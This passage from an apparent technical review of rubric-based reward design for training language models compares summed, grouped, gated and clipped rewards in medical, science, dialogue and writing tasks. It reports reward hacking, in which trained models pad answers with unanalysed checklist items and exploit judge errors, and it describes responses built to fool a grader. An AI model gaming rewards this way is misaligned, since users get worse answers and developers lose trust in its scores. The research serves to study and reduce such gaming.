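| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
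| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with a KL coefficient of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and improved coverage. ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a clause under which a failure, such as delaying urgent care, cancels the credit for the whole group. It did slightly better than grouping alone.

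Several simpler explanations don't fit the results. Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, and tripling the weight of critical criteria and dropping duplicates did not help either. The responses that came with the rubric dataset don't explain the problem, because ordinary supervised training on them raised appropriateness to 66.3.

Grouping improved coverage and appropriateness at once, and weaker optimization doesn't explain this benefit. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the summed reward lost most of its coverage gain and appropriateness barely recovered. At 0.04, both measures were close to the untrained model's, so the researchers say the penalty works only by stopping learning.

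### Why grouping changes the incentive

Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and a model meets three of them 90% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time. If the reward is a weighted sum, improving any criterion raises the expected reward at the same rate, a quarter of the group's weight. If the model is rewarded only when it meets all four, and the criteria are independent, the rate for each criterion is the group's weight times the probability of meeting the other three. That is 0.73 times the group's weight for the weak criterion and 0.16 times for each strong one. Grouping therefore directs training toward the weakest criterion. Concave shaping does this with continuous scores but cannot do it with yes-or-no verdicts.

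The researchers also checked the incentives before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Under the sum, mentioning an extra checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning added about 1 point, so the 0.9-point drop was within the judge's noise. A model could therefore gain reward by replacing advice with padding.

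Grouping the same criteria reduced the reward for padding to −0.3, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. If compensation were the whole problem, grouping should have made that penalty much larger. The penalty may have stayed small because many groups had already failed for another reason, so the omission couldn't lower their scores further. In this experiment, grouping worked mainly by removing easy points.

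All-or-nothing credit was also unnecessary. Partial credit worked about as well on the rewritten groups, and a single score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist worked as well as ProRubric, even though a judge who gives one overall score can still let strengths make up for weaknesses. None of the successful versions score each criterion alone and add the results. Combining everything into one all-or-nothing item gave an appropriateness of 36.9 but lower coverage, at 33.5. In about two thirds of the response groups, every response then got the same reward, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal.

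### Bad trades or bad verdicts

Grouping criteria can also hedge against the judge's mistakes. Suppose a response meets none of five criteria, and the judge wrongly passes each with a probability of 30%. Summing the criteria gives the response 30% of the available reward on average. Grouping them, so that all five must pass, gives it 0.24% if the mistakes are independent. But grouping also lowers the reward for good responses. If a response meets all five criteria and the judge wrongly fails each 10% of the time, its average reward is 90% with summing and 59% with grouping. Grouping gives little protection if one feature of the response, such as its length, makes the judge pass everything. The calculation also assumes a separate verdict on each criterion, whereas the judge in the experiment gave one verdict per group.

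The training rewards came from the model Doubao-mini, and the researchers evaluated the same responses with the related Doubao-lite. Comparing the two judges gives a rough idea of how much reward model error contributed.

| Effect of training on the sum | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Change in coverage | +5.5 | +17.7 |
| Change in appropriateness | −28.1 | −8.2 |

Even Doubao-lite, a close relative of the training judge, rated the answers as less appropriate after training, so the training judge's mistakes alone do not explain the decline. But Doubao-lite scored the results much higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, as one would expect if the model had learned to exploit errors that Doubao-lite shares with the training judge. Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek failed 27.5% of the physician criteria before training, and about 45% after training on the sum. The extra disagreement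 could reflect mistakes by either judge, though DeepSeek's agreement with physicians was nearly as high as the average physician's.

Grouping the original criteria improved appropriateness by 8.9 points when the judge was DeepSeek, 4.1 with Doubao-lite and 7.9 with GPT-5.6-luna. The benefit therefore does not depend on one judge, but the experiment does not separate the effect of preventing bad trades from that of making the judge harder to exploit. An ideal test would use criteria with known answers, so that the sum would contain no mistaken verdicts.

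### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the training in three other domains. To compare domains, they used four general criteria: whether a response deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, includes only useful material, and distinguishes supported claims from uncertain ones. The last column shows how much better the original criteria did when grouped than when summed, based on one run per domain.

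| Domain | Untrained score | Change with sum | Change with ProRubric | Gain from grouping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +11.0 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | +2.6 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +7.6 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.5 |

On writing tasks, training on the sum improved the answers, and grouping the original criteria made no reliable difference. The paper does not establish why, but one possible reason is that writing models blend extra material into the text instead of appending it.

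Science answers got worse under the sum, but grouping the criteria recovered little of the loss. Many science criteria require a derivation, so a model cannot earn credit just by mentioning a term, and 195 of 300 edits that tried this left the reward unchanged. Adding correct but unrequested material still raised the reward substantially, which made answers longer and less focused. Giving one holistic score for the original science criteria gained at most 3.2 points over the sum, and rewriting the criteria one by one, without grouping them, gained about 2. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites them, gained 7.5, so neither change was enough by itself in this domain.

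Whether these science answers were worse is debatable. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the sum-trained model to the untrained one in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs it decided. The sum also beat ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1, on a benchmark of research questions that rewards breadth. Letting strength on some criteria make up for weakness on others can be reasonable for a literature survey, where covering nine topics well may be worth missing the tenth, but it usually isn't for emergency advice.

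This pattern suggests that the harm from compensation depends on the task. Judge error could also be a cause, because the kinds of criteria differed between domains. Science averaged 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other domains had 27 to 32 positive ones.

### Requiring the essential criteria

A developer can limit compensation more selectively by deciding in advance which criteria are essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. The reward is a weighted sum of the criterion scores, but it becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1. A response with essential scores of 1 and 0.7 keeps its weighted sum, but one with 0.7 and 0.7 gets zero, even with full marks on everything else.

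With a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model, the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than training that checked only the final answer. The two methods also differed in what they scored and how, so these results don't isolate the effect of the gate.

Most of the method deals with wrong scores. Where possible, a language model extracts a value from the response and a program checks it against the correct answer, which the extracting model never sees. Accurate checking matters more with a gate, because one mistake on an essential criterion can wrongly release or cancel the credit for all the others. In an audit, the system wrongly gave credit in 11.5% of its verdicts on responses that never stated a final answer, and in 18.0% of those on responses written to fool it. Without the program that checks values, the rates were 15.1% and 21.2%.

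### Clipping both extremes

In their tests, Fan and colleagues define the better response as the one that meets more criteria, whichever ones they are, so meeting one criterion can acceptably compensate for missing another. But the judge's scores exaggerate some criteria, so a response can win because of one very confident verdict.

They divided the reward gap between two responses into three parts. The first depends on how many more criteria one response meets. The second reflects how strongly the judge tends to separate success from failure on the criteria where the responses differ. The third is the remaining variation in individual scores. With Mistral-7B as judge, the raw sum ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the second part favored the better response, but only 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

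The next table compares their remedy, two-sided clipping, with LSC on invented scores. The clipping range is −10 to 10, and the reference score is zero. A positive score means the response meets the criterion. A should rank above B, and C above D.

| Response | Scores | Criteria met | Raw sum | Clipped sum | LSC sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, −30 | 2 | −6 | 10 | −30 |
| B | 12, −8, −8 | 1 | −4 | −6 | −16 |
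| C | 8, 8, −10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | −10 |
| D | 30, −10, −10 | 1 | 10 | −10 | −20 |

The raw sum gets both pairs wrong, and clipping gets both right. LSC corrects the exaggerated high score in D but not the exaggerated low score in A, because it is nearly straight below the reference. If the judge exaggerates failures as often as successes, a concave function protects against only half of the exaggerated scores. Giving the lowest score extra weight makes sense when a low score means the response is unacceptable, but not when it may just be an unusually confident verdict.

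Fan and colleagues report that, on all their benchmarks, their method ranked responses better than the other methods they compared. It also gave the best result on a writing benchmark when they used it as a GRPO reward. This is evidence that errors in scores matter even when every trade-off between criteria is legitimate. It also suggests that limiting both extremes is a more natural remedy for such errors than concavity.

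### Adversarial preference weights

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) describes MAESTRO, a method for users who may want different trade-offs. It trains one language model to follow weights given in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The reward for a response is an ordinary weighted sum, so a user who asks for 100% helpfulness can get an answer that ignores harmlessness entirely.

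The method accounts for the worst case through its choice of training examples. An adversary controls a probability distribution over the weights and shifts it toward those for which the model currently earns the least. With raw scores, the adversary could simply favor whichever dimension has the smallest numbers, so it uses a smoothed version of each response's rank within the batch, which depends much less on a score's scale. Because the adversary controls a distribution instead of a single set of weights, training does not jump abruptly from one extreme preference to another.

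The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on two dialogue datasets and a summarization task. They measured how much of the range of possible trade-offs each method covered, and MAESTRO covered the most on all three pairs of dimensions in their main comparison. Its advantage over fixed distributions of weights was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness but substantial for humor and helpfulness. A distribution concentrated on balanced weights was the best fixed choice for the first pair and the worst for the second, which is a good reason to adapt the distribution during training.

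The adversary protects users whose preferences the model serves badly, which would be useful even with perfect reward models. These results therefore don't concern bad trade-offs within a response or errors in its scores. The researchers checked for exploitation by rescoring the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while a rival method that writes target scores into the prompt did much worse than before. So MAESTRO's advantage did not come only from fitting the reward models it trained on, but the check doesn't show that the adversary made exploitation less likely.

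### Qualities that nobody scores

All these methods work only with the scores they receive, which is a severe limitation when qualities compete for resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this case using a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes people care about. They prove that if the proxy increases continuously and strictly with each attribute it includes, and optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

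If the process stopped with some of an attribute that the proxy omits left over, moving resources from that attribute to one that the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the process could not have been at its optimum. This holds whatever the proxy's shape, as long as the proxy keeps rising as the attributes it includes increase.

For example, let a language model divide 12 units of effort among helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, where only the first two have scores and each unit of effort adds one point. The plain sum is highest whenever brevity gets nothing. The LSC sum with equal reference scores, the geometric mean and the minimum all favor 6 units each for helpfulness and harmlessness, and again nothing for brevity. They prevent compensation between the two scored qualities by taking from the unscored one. (The minimum does not rise strictly with each score, but the argument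 still works when the model can spread the extra effort over both.)

Flattening weakens this pressure without removing it. With both reference scores at 3, taking the last unit from brevity and dividing it equally raises the LSC sum by only 0.06, compared with 1 for the plain sum. A hard ceiling at 3 removes the pressure once both scores reach it, but it does not reward restoring brevity. Brevity could then get anything from 0 to 6 units, depending on other factors, such as a KL penalty that keeps the model near a reasonably brief reference policy.

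Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* for adding more objectives, so that each guards against excessive pursuit of the others. For instance, an objective for human autonomy might stop an agent from making people happy by confining them. They acknowledge that the argument depends on identifying all the fundamental objectives. A commenter objected that several objectives combined by a formula are really a single, more complicated objective. This matters here because the theorem applies to the combined formula just as it does to a single score.

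The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* show the same limitation. The training criteria mostly asked for useful content, and few if any penalized burying it. ProRubric reduced the damage, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's, and answers were more than three times as long. Its reward still added up scores from two to five groups, so extra material could earn credit in one group while another failed.

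Adding a criterion for the missing quality helped about as much as changing the formula. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist for whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the user. Under the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, while grouping the original criteria had raised it to 34.9. With both ProRubric and the new criterion, it reached 43.1. Since the new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, these gains show what a developer could achieve if they knew in advance which quality was missing.

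A KL penalty can protect a quality that the developer has not identified if the reference policy already has it. The penalty worked much better alongside ProRubric's own restraint than with a summed reward. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric kept appropriateness at 48.0 and raised coverage to 30.5, while the summed reward gave 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage.

Adding a score also adds a source of error. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on the new appropriateness criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of those failures and found 52% of them unwarranted. The training judge also failed 56% of answers that had only been paraphrased, so a combining rule that gave this score extra weight would often have corrected for a fault that did not exist.
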